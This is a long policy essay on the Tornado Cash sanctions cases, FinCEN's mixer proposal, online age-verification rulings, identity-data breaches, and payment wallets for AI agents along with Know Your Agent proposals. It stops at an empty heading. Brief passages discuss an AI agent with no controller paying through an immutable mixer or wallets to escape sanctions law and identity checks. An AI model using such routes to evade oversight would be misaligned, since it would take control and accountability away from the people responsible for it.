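Treasury officials complained that Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to adopt effective controls against laundering. That complaint makes sense for a business such as Blender.io, a mixer that OFAC had sanctioned in May 2022, but Tornado Cash was a software protocol. Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022) notes that OFAC had never sanctioned one before. The developers could screen visitors to the Tornado Cash website, and had started to do so that spring, but anyone with some technical skill could use the pools without the website.

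The sanctions required Americans to freeze and report any Tornado Cash property in their possession, and generally barred them from dealing with it in any way (U.S. Treasury Department, 2022). The ban applied regardless of where the money came from, so someone who had put lawfully earned ether into a pool in July 2022 could not take it out in September without a license from OFAC.

People could break the rules by accident, because a cryptocurrency user cannot refuse an incoming payment. Soon after the announcement, a prankster sent small amounts of ether through Tornado Cash to celebrities' public addresses, which meant the celebrities had technically received forbidden funds. OFAC replied that its rules applied to such payments but that it would not prioritize enforcement.

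OFAC replaced its original sanctions on Tornado Cash with new ones on November 8, 2022. The first version had listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address. The second listed 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organized through its DAO. The change was probably meant to strengthen OFAC's defense in two pending lawsuits, since it needed to show that some foreign person or organization had an interest in the software.

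### Matthew Green and the right to publish the code

The EFF was mainly concerned about the code, not the money. After the August announcement, the code-sharing website GitHub removed the main copy of Tornado Cash's source code and its primary developers' accounts. EFF accepted that GitHub could decide what to host, but feared that the government had frightened it into removing lawful speech. It was hard to tell what OFAC had banned. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) notes that the listing included the website's address and certain wallet addresses, but "Tornado Cash" was also the name of the project and its code.

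The EFF asked OFAC to explain the term. It also agreed to represent Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins computer scientist who had taught with the code and who reposted it on GitHub under his own name. Green was a careful choice of client because he had no stake in the mixer and wanted only to publish and study a program, as Daniel Bernstein had in the 1990s.

OFAC answered on September 13, about five weeks after announcing the sanctions. Its guidance allowed Americans to copy, publish, discuss and teach the code, as long as they did not use it for a prohibited transaction. They could also apply for licenses to recover money from the pools. GitHub restored the project soon afterward.

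Lia Holland (2022), campaigns director of Fight for the Future, argued in *Treasury's Tornado Cash clarifications aren't good enough* that the Treasury's clumsy listing had caused a panic among open-source developers, and called for lasting protection of the rights to code and to privacy. Holland had a point about lasting protection, since OFAC can change the guidance on its website whenever it likes. Still, Green got nearly everything he wanted without a lawsuit.

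In a brief to the Texas court that heard the users' lawsuit, EFF (2023) argued that the First Amendment protects the development and publication of Tornado Cash on GitHub, and that the listing was a vague and overbroad restriction on speech. EFF wrote that the government had a legitimate aim but had not tailored its action to it, because criminals were using the copy of the program that ran on Ethereum. Taking the readable version off GitHub, it said, did nothing to stop them and made Green's classes harder to teach.

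This argument is a strong defense of publication, but it does not help people who want to use the mixer. A court could accept it in full and still let OFAC punish anyone who deposited ether.

### Two lawsuits and two early defeats

Coinbase funded the users' lawsuit, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, which began in Texas in September 2022. None of the six plaintiffs was under suspicion, and most had an ordinary reason for wanting privacy. Tyler Almeida had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale had learned that someone had connected his cryptocurrency activity to his home address. Joseph Van Loon wanted to run a blockchain service without attracting attacks.

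The plaintiffs' main argument concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind both these sanctions and the proposed cloud rule. It lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. OFAC therefore had to show that Tornado Cash was a foreign person or organization, that the smart contracts were property, and that Tornado Cash had an interest in them. The plaintiffs disputed all three points. They also claimed violations of the First Amendment and of the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking property without due process.

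In August 2023, Judge Robert Pitman ruled for the Treasury on every claim. He found that the developers and the DAO together formed an organization that OFAC could sanction. He treated the smart contracts as property because they resembled a standing offer to the public, like a vending machine. He thought the DAO had an interest in them because it profited from the mixing.

His reasoning on free speech should worry groups that hope to use the First Amendment against identity rules. He agreed that the plaintiffs had a right to donate to controversial causes, but not that they had a right to do so through a particular service. He also reasoned that they could still study and teach the code. A court could apply similar reasoning to an identity rule for wallets or servers if people still had another way to donate or publish. EFF thought the case had only partly addressed its concerns about programmers'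 rights.

Coin Center and several cryptocurrency users filed a separate suit in Florida in October 2022. They argued that a person who moves her own ether between her own addresses is not doing business with a foreigner, or with anyone else, so a law about foreign interests should not apply to her. A federal judge upheld the sanctions in October 2023, and Coin Center appealed to the Eleventh Circuit.

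### How the Fifth Circuit read "property"

Between those defeats and the *Van Loon* appeal decision, the Supreme Court changed how judges review agencies' readings of statutes. Under the Chevron doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, even when they would have read it differently. The Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about fishing regulation, and judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best.

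The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the Tornado Cash users on November 26, 2024. Willett, writing for all three judges, held that Pitman had been wrong to give OFAC's definition of property "heightened deference". He then worked through the question in steps:

- The 1977 law does not define property, so the word has its ordinary meaning.
- Dictionaries, earlier cases and the Treasury's own brief all describe property as something a person can own.
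- An owner has some control over a thing and can usually keep other people from using it.
- Nobody can change the immutable pools or keep anyone out of them, so nobody can own them.
- OFAC can block only property, so it cannot block the pools.

OFAC's own definition of property was longer and covered "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and services. Willett answered that everything on OFAC's list is something people can own. He also held that a smart contract of this kind is not a contract, because a contract needs at least two parties and there is no one behind the pool to make an agreement. He rejected Pitman's comparison to a vending machine for the same reason, since the machine's owner can restock it, unplug it or haul it away, and nobody can do that to a pool.

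Willett also did not accept that the pools were a service. He took a service to require human effort, and regarded the pools as a tool. Last, the Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett found that any fees came through the changeable registry of relayers rather than the pools, and that the Treasury had not shown that any foreigner had received them.

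The law firm Steptoe called the decision a rare loss for OFAC in *In Significant Win for Digital Asset Industry, the Fifth Circuit Invalidates Sanctions*. *Loper Bright* clearly made the ruling easier to reach, but it may not have been essential. Congress expressly let the president write definitions under the 1977 law, and the Supreme Court had said in *Loper Bright* that judges should respect such powers. Willett avoided the question of deference by finding that the Treasury lost even under its own definition. Courts may therefore still give an agency some deference when opponents challenge a future rule, especially where Congress has told the agency to define the terms.

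The opinion's reasoning about ownership is convincing as a reading of the statute, but its reasoning about the sanctions' effect is weaker. Willett observed that the sanctions did not stop North Koreans from withdrawing their money, since the pools kept running. That is true, but sanctions work mostly by deterring everyone else. A pool hides a thief only among its other users, so driving Americans away from Tornado Cash would have made stolen money easier to trace. The sanctions could therefore have hurt North Korea without blocking any withdrawals, though only by taking privacy from people who had done nothing wrong.

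### The end of the sanctions

The Fifth Circuit sent the case back to Pitman with instructions to rule for the users. The Treasury tried to end the case before he ruled. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* recounts that on March 18, 2025, the Treasury asked him to pause the case while OFAC took Tornado Cash off its list, and argued that the removal would give the users all the relief they were entitled to. OFAC removed Tornado Cash on March 21.

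On April 28 Pitman ruled that the case was not moot because the Treasury had not promised to leave Tornado Cash off the list. He declared the sanctions unlawful and permanently barred the department from enforcing them. If he had found the case moot, the users would have had no final judgment, and OFAC could have tried to impose the same sanctions again.

Coin Center's case ended less conclusively, without a ruling in its favor. It agreed with the Treasury to ask the Eleventh Circuit to close the appeal because the government considered the dispute moot once it had lifted the sanctions, according to The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to* (2025). CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports that on July 3, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit vacated the Florida ruling against Coin Center and told the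 lower court to dismiss the case.

The ending also ruled out Supreme Court review in either case. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) had raised the possibility that the two appeals courts would disagree, which is a common reason for the justices to take a case. The Fifth Circuit's reading binds federal courts in three states, and judges elsewhere may choose whether to follow it.

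### How far the ruling reaches

Congress could undo most of the victory by adding a few words to the 1977 law. Willett wrote that perhaps Congress would update the statute to target modern technologies such as mixers. The campaign against the 1998 bank proposal had the same weakness. An amended law would still have to satisfy the Constitution, but the *Van Loon* plaintiffs lost their First and Fifth Amendment claims before Pitman and chose not to appeal them, so the case offers no constitutional protection against such a law.

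Relying on the statutory argument about property made sense for the plaintiffs because judges generally prefer to decide a case on a statute if they can, and that argument was enough to win. It was less useful to the EFF, which had hoped for a ruling on the right to publish code.

OFAC can still sanction people. In August 2023 it sanctioned Roman Semenov, one of Tornado Cash's developers, and nothing in the Fifth Circuit's opinion prevents that. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash counts as an organization, or whether it has an interest in the pools. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted a second developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and violating sanctions.

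The ruling would give little help to most cryptocurrency services because somebody controls them. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, many DAOs keep some power over the services they run, and the court's reasoning is unlikely to apply to those services. OFAC had a much stronger legal position when it sanctioned Sinbad, a mixer with human operators, in November 2023. Its position would also be much stronger if it listed only the changeable parts of a system like Tornado Cash and had better evidence about who collects the fees.

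This gives developers a reason to give up all control of their software, because keeping the ability to fix a bug or shut out a thief may expose it to sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes a conflict with legislation that requires the smart contracts of such organizations to be open to amendment, since a developer who obeys it may give OFAC something to block. Willett acknowledged that leaving "certain uncontrollable technology" beyond OFAC's reach has real drawbacks, but thought that only Congress could address them.

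The ruling has even less to do with identity checks on rented computers. A cloud company owns its servers, can shut them off and can refuse a customer, so none of the reasoning about pools applies to it. Nor does that reasoning apply to an exchange, or to a stablecoin issuer, which can freeze its coins.

The decision would benefit anyone who used an immutable mixer, including an AI agent that paid its bills through one. If nobody controlled the agent, OFAC might also have trouble applying the 1977 law, which depends on the interest of a foreign country or national, because the agent is neither. But the agent would still need a server company willing to take its money, and the government can regulate that company directly.

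### FinCEN's proposal on mixer transactions

While the lawsuits were under way, FinCEN tried to regulate mixing through the businesses that deal with mixers' users. Its *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing*, published on October 23, 2023, would have required American banks, exchanges and other financial firms to record and report transactions that involved mixers. The proposal would have covered even mixers that nobody owned or controlled, because it placed no duties on the mixers themselves.

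FinCEN relied on section 311 of the Patriot Act, which lets the Treasury impose special measures on foreign banks, countries or types of transaction that it considers a primary money laundering concern. It had never before applied the section to a class of transactions. It cited the use of mixers by Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad and North Korea, and published the proposal just over two weeks after Hamas's October 7 attack on Israel.

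Under the proposal, an exchange would have had to file a report whenever it knew, suspected or had reason to suspect that a customer's transaction involved mixing with a foreign connection, as K2 Integrity's *Summary of What Has Happened and What Is Yet to Come* explains. The report, due within 30 days, would have included the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, along with the wallet addresses, transaction hash and IP address used. The proposal set no minimum amount, so a $20 payment could have led to a report.

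The requirement of a foreign connection would have excluded very few mixer transactions, because Tornado Cash has no location and an exchange seldom knows where a pool's other users live. A cautious firm would have reported nearly all such transactions.

Opponents had three months to comment, until January 22, 2024. The trade group Blockchain Association (2024) and the venture capital firm a16z (2024) sent letters on the last day, and a16z offered to meet FinCEN's staff.

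Critics' best argument concerned the definition of mixing, which covered pools like those of Tornado Cash but also splitting a payment into smaller ones, exchanging one cryptocurrency for another, delaying a transaction and using an address only once. On a literal reading, a customer could have triggered a report by using a wallet that created a new address for each payment by default. FinCEN exempted some of the internal methods that exchanges use to process payments, provided the exchanges kept records, but the exemption did not cover people using their own wallets.

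Civil-liberties groups objected more broadly that the rule would have treated the wish for privacy as suspicious in itself. If Almeida had cashed out the rest of his ether at an exchange, the exchange would have had to file a report on his donation to Ukraine. FinCEN could fairly reply that it was asking for information rather than banning anything, which was a milder step than OFAC's sanctions. But a dissident who uses a mixer to keep her name from a government gains little if an exchange then sends her name to one.

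The proposal would have been harder to challenge in court than the sanctions. Exchanges would have reported on their own customers, whose records have no Fourth Amendment protection under *United States v. Miller*. Congress had also explicitly authorized reporting on classes of transactions, which would have left less room for an argument like the one that won *Van Loon*. Opponents would probably have had to argue that the definition was arbitrary or that the reports exposed donors.

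FinCEN never issued a final rule and withdrew the mixer proposal on October 5, 2026. In the same announcement, it formally withdrew the wallet proposal, which the Treasury's regulatory agenda had listed as withdrawn since April 2024. FinCEN (2026) stated that it had considered the comments and was acting as part of the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda. It did not concede that the critics were right about the definition, or that it lacked the power to require the reports.

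Section 311 is still in force. It also allows the Treasury to impose such record-keeping and reporting duties immediately, by an order lasting up to 120 days, if the department proposes a regular rule at the same time.

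## Age checks online and the 2025 Supreme Court ruling

While federal agencies were dropping their identity rules for cryptocurrency, state legislatures were making people prove their age online. By June 2025, Texas and at least 21 other states required age checks on pornographic websites. That month the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law 6–3, and states have since won several appeals over age checks for social media and app stores.

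Age checks require proof only of a person's age, while KYC rules require proof of identity, but both often involve sending a company a driver's license. The age cases are therefore the largest recent test of whether courts will let a government require people to identify themselves before they use a computer.

### The Texas law and the case against it

Texas passed H.B. 1181 in 2023 with only one legislator opposed. The law requires commercial websites to check that each visitor is an adult if more than a third of their material is sexual and "harmful to minors". The check must use government identification or records of transactions such as a mortgage. Penalties can reach $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if minors gain access. The law also bars the sites and their verification services from keeping identifying information, whereas KYC rules require businesses to keep it for years.

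A trade association for the pornography industry, several website companies and a performer sued. The ACLU helped represent them, and the EFF filed a supporting brief. They argued that showing a license online is much riskier than showing it to a store clerk, who glances at it and hands it back. A website receives data that it could store, connect to what the visitor watches, and lose to a hacker. Some adults would stay away for that reason, and others have no suitable documents. The challengers also argued that filtering software on children's devices would protect children without burdening adults.

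Judge David Ezra accepted much of this. He found that Texas had a legitimate goal but had "more effective and less restrictive" ways to reach it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. The Fifth Circuit disagreed about the age checks, and the challengers appealed.

### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

The outcome depended largely on whether the justices applied strict or intermediate scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025), strict scrutiny requires the government to prove that a law restricts speech as little as possible while serving a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny requires it to prove that the law is not substantially broader than necessary to serve an important interest.

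Under the first test, Texas would have had to show that filters could not protect children as well as age checks do, while under the second it could keep the checks even if filters worked better.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out speech by its content, and few such laws survive. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court had only once applied strict scrutiny in a First Amendment case and upheld the law. That law banned material support for foreign terrorist groups, and the justices had deferred to the executive branch on national security. A government defending identity checks after a rogue AI outbreak would probably cite the terrorism case.

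Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. States may keep children from sexual material that adults have a right to see, and he reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it. Texas already requires proof of age from people who want to buy alcohol, get a handgun license or marry. He concluded that adults have a right to the material but "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". He considered any burden on them incidental, like the burden on war protesters from the ban on destroying draft cards that the Court upheld in 1968.

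The challengers relied on decisions from 1997 and 2004 against federal laws meant to keep online sexual material from children. Thomas classified those laws as bans, because a publisher who checked ages could still face prosecution and have to raise the checks as a defense. He also noted that the internet had changed a great deal since the 1990s.

Thomas addressed privacy in one paragraph, writing that visitors deal only with the website or its verification service, that both have "every incentive" to protect them, and that embarrassment about pornography has never exempted the industry from regulation. That paragraph is the weakest part of the opinion, because companies with strong incentives to protect data still lose it.

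Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny, as she said the Court had done in four similar cases. She found the majority's reasoning circular because it built the burden of an age check into its definition of the adults' right. She also thought a website check was very different from showing an ID card at a club door, because the website's operator might sell the information or receive a subpoena for it.

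But Kagan also wrote that the Texas law might well pass strict scrutiny. Even the justices most sympathetic to the EFF's position did not think adults have an absolute right to avoid identification online.

Her dissent also cites the trial court's finding that age checks cost at least $40,000 per 100,000 visitors, or 40 cents each. The Commerce Department had estimated that checking each foreign cloud customer would cost $39. The cloud rule required more information, but if automated checks could collect it for only a few dollars, the argument that server companies cannot afford to identify customers would be much weaker.

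### What the ruling leaves open

AEI's *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* reads the case narrowly because the case concerned only material that minors have no right to see. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court has so far let legislatures draw a different line for children only for sexual material. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The majority in *Paxton* did not decide whether Texas could make a website check the ages of visitors who wanted only its non-sexual pages.

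The danger for opponents is that courts will extend the ruling's reasoning. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the justices invented a category of "partially protected speech" with weaker protection. The Congressional Research Service suggests that courts could apply intermediate scrutiny more widely to laws aimed at unprotected speech, such as fraud, even when they also burden lawful speech.

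A rule requiring identification from everyone who rents a server would not depend on what customers publish, so strict scrutiny would probably not apply even without *Paxton*. The government would argue that renting a computer is conduct rather than speech, and might ask for a test even easier to meet than intermediate scrutiny. Opponents would do better to argue for intermediate scrutiny and then challenge the rule as too broad. A government that fears AI systems that need powerful chips has little reason to identify someone who rents a $6 server for a choir's website.

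Opponents could also use the majority's reliance on tradition. Stores have asked for proof of age for decades, and banks have identified customers under federal rules since the 1970s, but there is no comparable tradition of identifying people who rent computers. That argument would help a challenge to identity checks on servers more than a challenge to checks on wallets.

### The lower courts since June 2025

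Texas passed a second law, Senate Bill 2420, that requires app stores to verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. The trade group CCIA, which had also opposed the cloud rule, and a student group sued. In December 2025, Judge Robert Pitman, who had ruled for the Treasury on Tornado Cash, blocked the law. He compared it to making every bookstore check every customer's age at the door (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*).

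The law stayed blocked for five months. In late May 2026 the Fifth Circuit let Texas enforce it during the appeal, finding that the state would probably win, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. On July 6 Justice Samuel Alito refused to intervene, in two one-sentence orders that gave no reasons (AP's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing a law requiring age verification* (2026)). Neither order settles whether the law is constitutional, but Texans have to go through the checks in the meantime.

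Other appeals had the same result. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick and Gellis (2026) partly blame internet companies for the spread of such laws, since most of them stayed out of *Paxton* to avoid defending pornography.

In October the Eleventh Circuit ruled for Florida and Georgia within about a day of each other. According to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026), the court let Florida bar children under 14 from social media with addictive features, reasoning that the law does not regulate what the sites publish. A court could likewise say that an identity check for servers does not regulate what is published on them.

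Georgia requires social media companies to verify the ages of all users and get parents' consent for those under 16. The trade group NetChoice challenged the whole law instead of its effect on particular sites, so it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses were substantial compared with its legitimate ones. It lost because it had not supplied the evidence. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the judges' complaint that NetChoice had not even listed all of its members that the law covered. A group that challenged a cloud identity rule as a whole would have more trouble showing this, because most cloud customers are businesses with no free-speech complaint. An anonymous publisher who rents a server would be a better plaintiff.

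In July 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel gave opponents a partial victory by upholding part of a block on a Texas law that makes companies filter content for minors, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*. On October 28 the full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's opinion in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026).

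### California moves the question into the operating system

California's Digital Age Assurance Act, known as AB 1043, will require operating systems to ask for the user's age or date of birth during device setup, starting on January 1, 2027. The operating system can share the user's age range with app developers on request. Biometric Update's *California's OS-based age verification law challenges open-source community* calls this a declared-age model because users state their own age. They don't have to show a document, so the law collects little that a thief could use, but children can lie about their age.

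Open-source developers objected because volunteers make many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and often keep no user accounts. Some projects chose to block users rather than comply. The EFF objected that the law threatened anonymity, privacy and security. It became more alarmed in 2026, when a follow-up bill, AB 1856, proposed requiring all web browsers and websites to request users' ages. On May 11, the EFF sent legislators a letter opposing the bill (EFF, 2026).

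Legislators then dropped the browser and website requirement and exempted open-source operating systems. EFF withdrew its opposition to AB 1856 but still opposed the original law. The Assembly approved the final text 69 to 0 on August 27, according to the California Legislature's *California AB1856* (2026). At the end of August, the bill had not reached the governor.

The EFF got more from this negotiation than opponents have kept from most of the recent lawsuits. The exemption may also be broader than legislators intended. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) notes that the exemption covers any entity that distributes a qualifying open-source system or application, so Microsoft and Google could try to claim it.

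### Stolen identity records

Several large breaches support the warning that companies will fail to protect the identity documents they collect. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attacker had compromised a customer-service contractor. The attacker may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, many of which users had sent to appeal a decision about their age.

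In Coinbase's 2025 breach, criminals bribed overseas customer-support workers to copy customer data, including know-your-customer (KYC) records. The company told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 69,461 people. The thieves got names, home addresses, images of driver's licenses and passports, account balances and transaction histories. A list that connects balances to home addresses puts people who own a lot of cryptocurrency in physical as well as financial danger.

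The 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax was far larger, exposing names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers belonging to about 147 million people, according to the Federal Trade Commission. Equifax did not collect these records through age checks, but banks may use credit bureau files to verify new customers, so the theft also gave criminals answers they could use to pass identity checks.

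These cases show that a legal or commercial incentive to protect records is not enough, and that the weak point is often a contractor or an employee rather than the company's own software. They don't show how often a check leads to a theft, because nobody publishes how many documents companies have collected and kept safe.

### Doctorow's criticism and checks without names

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and longtime EFF activist, made the broadest version of this argument in *Autodoxing* (November 2026). He writes that there is no such thing as age verification, only "spying on *everyone*, all the time". He argues that a website cannot pick out children without checking adults, just as a cloud company cannot pick out foreigners without checking Americans. He is certain that the data will eventually leak, and notes that regulators let Equifax keep buying other data companies after its breach.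 He also dismisses every promise of a privacy-preserving check.

Supporters can reply that children also lack privacy on phones without age checks. According to AP, Texas's lawyers argued that a child with access to an app store can agree to the sale of her own data without her parents' knowledge. Supporters' best answer to the danger of theft is a check that leaves no data worth stealing. A government office or company examines a passport once and puts a signed credential on the owner's phone. When a website needs to check that the owner is over 18, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that the birth date in the credential is early enough. A well-designed system also keeps the issuer from learning which site the owner visited. In July 2025, the European Commission released a prototype app meant to tell websites only whether a user is old enough.

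The cryptography for such a proof works, so Doctorow is wrong if he means that it is impossible. But somebody still has to inspect the passport, people without documents are still excluded, and a child can borrow a parent's phone. Designers who try to stop people from lending credentials may have to make separate uses of the same credential traceable.

His criticism is much stronger against the laws that legislators have passed. Texas accepts ordinary identification, and the justices declined to decide whether its law allowed face scans, which the challengers considered more private. Under strict scrutiny, opponents could have argued that a state must use zero-knowledge proofs wherever they are as effective as a license, but under intermediate scrutiny a state can choose the license.

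Anonymous proofs also work better for age checks than for know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A website can discard its record of a visitor once it has confirmed that she is an adult, but an investigator who finds that a rented server is being used to attack a hospital needs a record that connects the account to a person.

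## AI agents that hold money and proposals to identify them, 2025 to 2026

AI agents make it harder for an investigator to trace a payment or a rented server to a person, because an agent may open the wallet, choose the purchase and pay without its user approving any of it. Since 2025, companies have built payment systems in which an agent can open a wallet with only an email address. Researchers and payment firms have proposed ways to identify agents, often under the name Know Your Agent, but no American law appears to require any of them. Amazon has made the most forceful demand for identification. It used the federal hacking law against an agent that did not identify itself, and lost on appeal in August 2026.

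### One purchase with an agent wallet

Coinbase released its Agentic Wallets on February 11, 2026. In the announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the company complained that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point".

An agent asked for a report on some farmland might find a company that sells satellite images for five cents each. To buy them, the agent first needs a wallet. It submits an email address, and Coinbase sends a six-digit code there for the agent to enter. In *authenticate-wallet*, a set of instructions for agents, Coinbase tells an agent that can read email to get the code itself, and any other agent to ask its human for it. These steps don't involve a name, a birth date or a document.

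The user then has to put money in the wallet, and this is when a business is most likely to know who she is. Coinbase's agent wallets hold USDC, a stablecoin worth one dollar. If the user buys it with a debit card, the bank that issued the card has already identified her. Coinbase has let Americans without a Coinbase account buy up to $500 a week by card, and Coinbase's *How it works* gives a limit of $2,500 a week for card purchases. But anyone can also send USDC straight to a wallet's address, whether the sender is a verified customer of an exchange, another agent or a thief. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists this method for its own customers' agent wallets.

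The purchase itself uses x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025. Cloudflare's *x402* describes the steps:

1. The agent asks the image company's server for the picture.
2. The server answers with web code 402, "Payment Required", and states the price, the coin and network it accepts, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment for five cents, and the agent repeats its request with the payment attached.
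4. The server checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain, or has a company called a facilitator do both.
5. The server sends the picture.

The payment takes a few seconds. According to Base's *Pay for services with x402*, the agent doesn't need human approval, an account with the seller or any earlier relationship. The image company learns a wallet address and probably an internet address. The facilitator sees the payment but never holds the money.

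The payment also appears on a public blockchain, so an agent that buys two hundred news articles a month with one wallet leaves a public list of the publishers it paid. The wallet hides the user's name from the seller but protects her privacy less than cash would.

Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* lets the user set spending limits per session and per transaction, which the system enforces before it sends any money. She can also cap a single request. Coinbase counts in millionths of a dollar, so a cap of 50,000 would just cover the five-cent picture. These limits protect her from a careless or hijacked agent, but they don't depend on who she is, and they may be only as secure as her email account. The *Quickstart* for the agent wallet from Circle, which issues USDC, warns users never to give an agent unrestricted access to their email, because anyone who can read the login code can change the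 spending rules. Coinbase's instructions allow users to give an agent that access.

Coinbase keeps the private keys on its own systems, checks every transfer against OFAC's sanctions lists and blocks payments it considers high-risk, but it calls the product a "self-custody wallet". People in the older disputes assumed that a company either held the keys and knew the customer, or did neither. Coinbase holds the keys but may know only the customer's email address, so it is unclear whether FinCEN would treat the wallet as hosted.

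### The same agent with a person's own account

Coinbase also offers a more conventional arrangement, Coinbase for Agents, in which a customer connects an agent to her own account. She can limit the agent to a separate portfolio so that it cannot access the rest of her money, which Coinbase compares to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account. Coinbase already knows the customer's identity and applies its usual transaction monitoring.

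A card payment reveals more. If the agent buys shoes with the card saved in the user's account at a shop, the shop gets her name and delivery address, and her bank can connect the charge to the identity documents it checked when she became a customer. She can also dispute the charge for months. Coinbase's *x402 Whitepaper* treats these reversals as a defect, along with the one to three days that bank transfers take. The criticism is fair for a five-cent picture, since the fee on a card payment could exceed the price, but a buyer whose shoes never arrived would probably want to be able to reverse the payment.

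### Armstrong's argument

Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, argues that AI agents will pay with cryptocurrency because they can hold a cryptocurrency wallet but cannot pass a bank's identity checks. He is right about the checks, since the federal rule requires banks to collect a date of birth and a street address, and a program has neither. But an agent does not need its own bank account, because a person or company can hold the account and let the agent spend from it, as with payroll software. Armstrong's argument applies best to agents whose users cannot or will not do this, and to agents that have no user.

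A regulator could see this last case as a gap in the law, because an agent that earns USDC and spends it through x402 may never deal with a business that has to identify its customers. *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm Clifford Chance's notes on a June meeting, records that companies are building these payment systems largely outside existing regulation. Participants worried that regulators would put the whole burden on banks and other firms they already supervise. One thought that an agent's identity would ultimately depend on who owned the hardware, which would lead regulators back to cloud companies.

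The market is still small. Roundtable participants heard that x402 had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but that volume had since fallen considerably. Some of the early activity may have come from incentives rather than real demand.

### Three designs for Know Your Agent

Proposals to identify agents are older than Coinbase's wallets. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggested giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, much as each aircraft has its own registration. Anyone dealing with the system could use the ID to look up its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctioned.

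The strictest design would connect every such ID to a verified person or company. An AI provider would check the user's passport or company registration and give the agent a signed credential. A shop would see a number and the provider's name, and only the provider would know whose agent it was. If shops checked each credential with the provider, it might also learn every shop the agent visited. Officials could demand the user's name from the provider, and under *United States v. Miller* the user would probably have no Fourth Amendment objection. This design would help investigators most, but it would create the same stores of identity documents that privacy groups object to elsewhere.

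A second approach is to record what the user has authorized. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked digital tokens that identify the user, identify the agent and state what the agent may do. The system is built on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes how a shop or public office would handle an agent's request. It checks the operator's signature, checks that the permission covers this exact action and is still valid, applies its own limits and issues a receipt. The roundtable discussed a customer who sets a maximum of £200 and whose agent finds the product for £202. With a signed record of her limit, the shop would know to refuse the sale or ask her.

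The shop would have to learn which company ran the agent and what the user had allowed, but not always her name. If she allowed the agent to spend "up to £200", the shop could also learn the most she would pay, which she would rather hide. The provider would learn what she asked the agent to do. The government could obtain better evidence than a card statement, because the record would include her instructions as well as her purchases.

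ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard proposed in August 2025, identifies AI agents without requiring anyone's legal name. An agent's owner registers it on the blockchain and gets a numbered token that points to a description of the agent and how to reach it. Other registries hold customers' feedback and the results of outside checks on the agent's work. A shop would see the agent's history and its owner's wallet address. No provider would have to know who the owner is, and the government would see only what the public sees, unless it could connect the address to a person through an exchange. But an owner can abandon a bad reputation by registering the agent again, or sell a token with a good one, so a shop may learn little from a clean history about who runs the agent now.

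All three designs fail if an agent presents no credentials, and Loosemore expects many agents to present none. An agent that works inside a person's browser sends websites the same cookies and device signals as the person. He therefore wants limits that apply to an action whether a person or a program requests it, such as spending caps and a fresh confirmation before anything irreversible. A shop could instead refuse all visitors without a credential, but human customers would then need one too, much as Americans might have had to show identification under the proposed cloud rule.

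### Standards and rules so far

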